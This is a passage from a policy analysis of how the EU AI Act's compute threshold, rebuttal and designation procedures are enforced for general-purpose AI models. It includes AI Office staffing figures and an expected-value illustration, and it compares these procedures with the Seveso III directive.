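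Providers can also discuss a doubtful classification in the AI Office's compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". An official might persuade a provider to drop a weak argument, or the provider might persuade the official that its compute estimate was wrong. Either result would be confidential. But a dialogue can't formally end a provider's duties for a model above the threshold, so it is only a partial substitute for a rebuttal.

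### Whether the AI Act is too new

If the routes are unused because they are new, use should increase as companies and officials gain experience. Newness cannot explain the Seveso record, since Article 4 is more than a decade old. It explains some parts of the AI record better than others.

Providers have been able to file rebuttals since August 2025. Filing did not depend on the Commission having the power to issue fines, and the guidelines on what to submit came out in July 2025. By December 2026, providers had had sixteen months to file, which is enough time for a few attempts but probably not for a settled practice to develop.

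Designation depends more on institutions that hardly existed in 2025. The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026 and gained its enforcement powers in August. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to their models for evaluation and how the Commission conducts cases that may lead to a fine. Before August, the Commission could legally designate a model but would have struggled to make an unwilling provider comply.

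The AI Office is also small for the work it has to do. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, though Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, an increase of about a quarter, but they depend on funding in the 2027 EU budget.

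Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This is sensible for a small staff, but it would leave little time to assess models below the threshold, because most of the leading models are presumably above it.

The first requests for information fit this pattern. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined the compliance dialogues. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies.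 It added that the requests had also gone to Chinese companies and that the requests did not in themselves establish any breach.

The Commission was thus still collecting basic documents that every provider of a general-purpose model must produce, and it would find it hard to designate a model under Annex XIII without some of the same information. The AI Accountability Lab found a published training-data summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, although reports described Kimi K3, from the Chinese provider Moonshot, as comparable with the larger US models. If Kimi K3 is below 10^25 FLOP and available in the EU, it could be a candidate for designation. If it is above the threshold, Moonshot should have notified the Commission, and the public cannot tell whether it did.

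If capable models below the threshold are on the market after August 2027 and the Commission still designates none, lack of time will no longer be a good explanation. The transition period for older models will have ended, the panel will have worked for more than a year, and the AI Office may have its extra staff.

At present, the AI Act's newness and the review of its threshold together explain the lack of designations fairly well. The cost of proof better explains the lack of rebuttals, if there really have been none. The Seveso III procedure is most likely used so rarely because the test is strict and costly to meet, and companies' inability to start the procedure themselves adds to this.

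### Whether an unused route can still affect behaviour

The Commission's power to designate capable models below 10^25 FLOP can influence developers before the Commission uses it, because a developer that expects such designations gains less by stopping just short of the threshold.

Suppose the heavier duties would cost a developer €5 million, and limiting its training compute to avoid them would cost €4.5 million in lost sales. With no risk of designation, limiting compute saves €500,000. If the Commission has a probability d of designating the model anyway, the expected gain from staying below the threshold is:

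(1 − d) × €5 million − €4.5 million

The gain disappears once d exceeds 10%. A fairly small chance of designation could therefore change a developer's decision, but only if the developer believes that chance is real. A first designation would probably lead many developers to raise their estimates of it at once. This may be why Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to shape the years that follow.

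In the industry submission, companies warn that adding the compute for later modifications to a model's original total could discourage minor safety work. For example, a model at 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its provider used another 10^23 FLOP to train it to refuse dangerous requests. These companies wanted the rule changed, and their submission gives no example of a developer that avoided such work. Outsiders can't check whether an unusual number of models sit just below the threshold, because too few developers publish their compute.

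An unused rebuttal route may still help providers in discussions with the AI Office, because officials know that a provider with strong evidence can demand a reasoned decision. It may also make the threshold easier to defend in court, since a judge who considers 10^25 FLOP a rough measure might accept it more readily if providers can contest the result. That defence would be weaker if a provider could show that no provider had a realistic chance of success.

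Article 4 probably has less influence on companies, since they cannot use it themselves and have no example of a successful exclusion to follow. The battery recycler with 150 tonnes of lead is more likely to consider keeping its stock below 100 tonnes by accepting smaller, more frequent deliveries. If it held no significant amounts of other dangerous substances, this would take it out of the lower tier, but it would also put more lorries carrying lead on the road.
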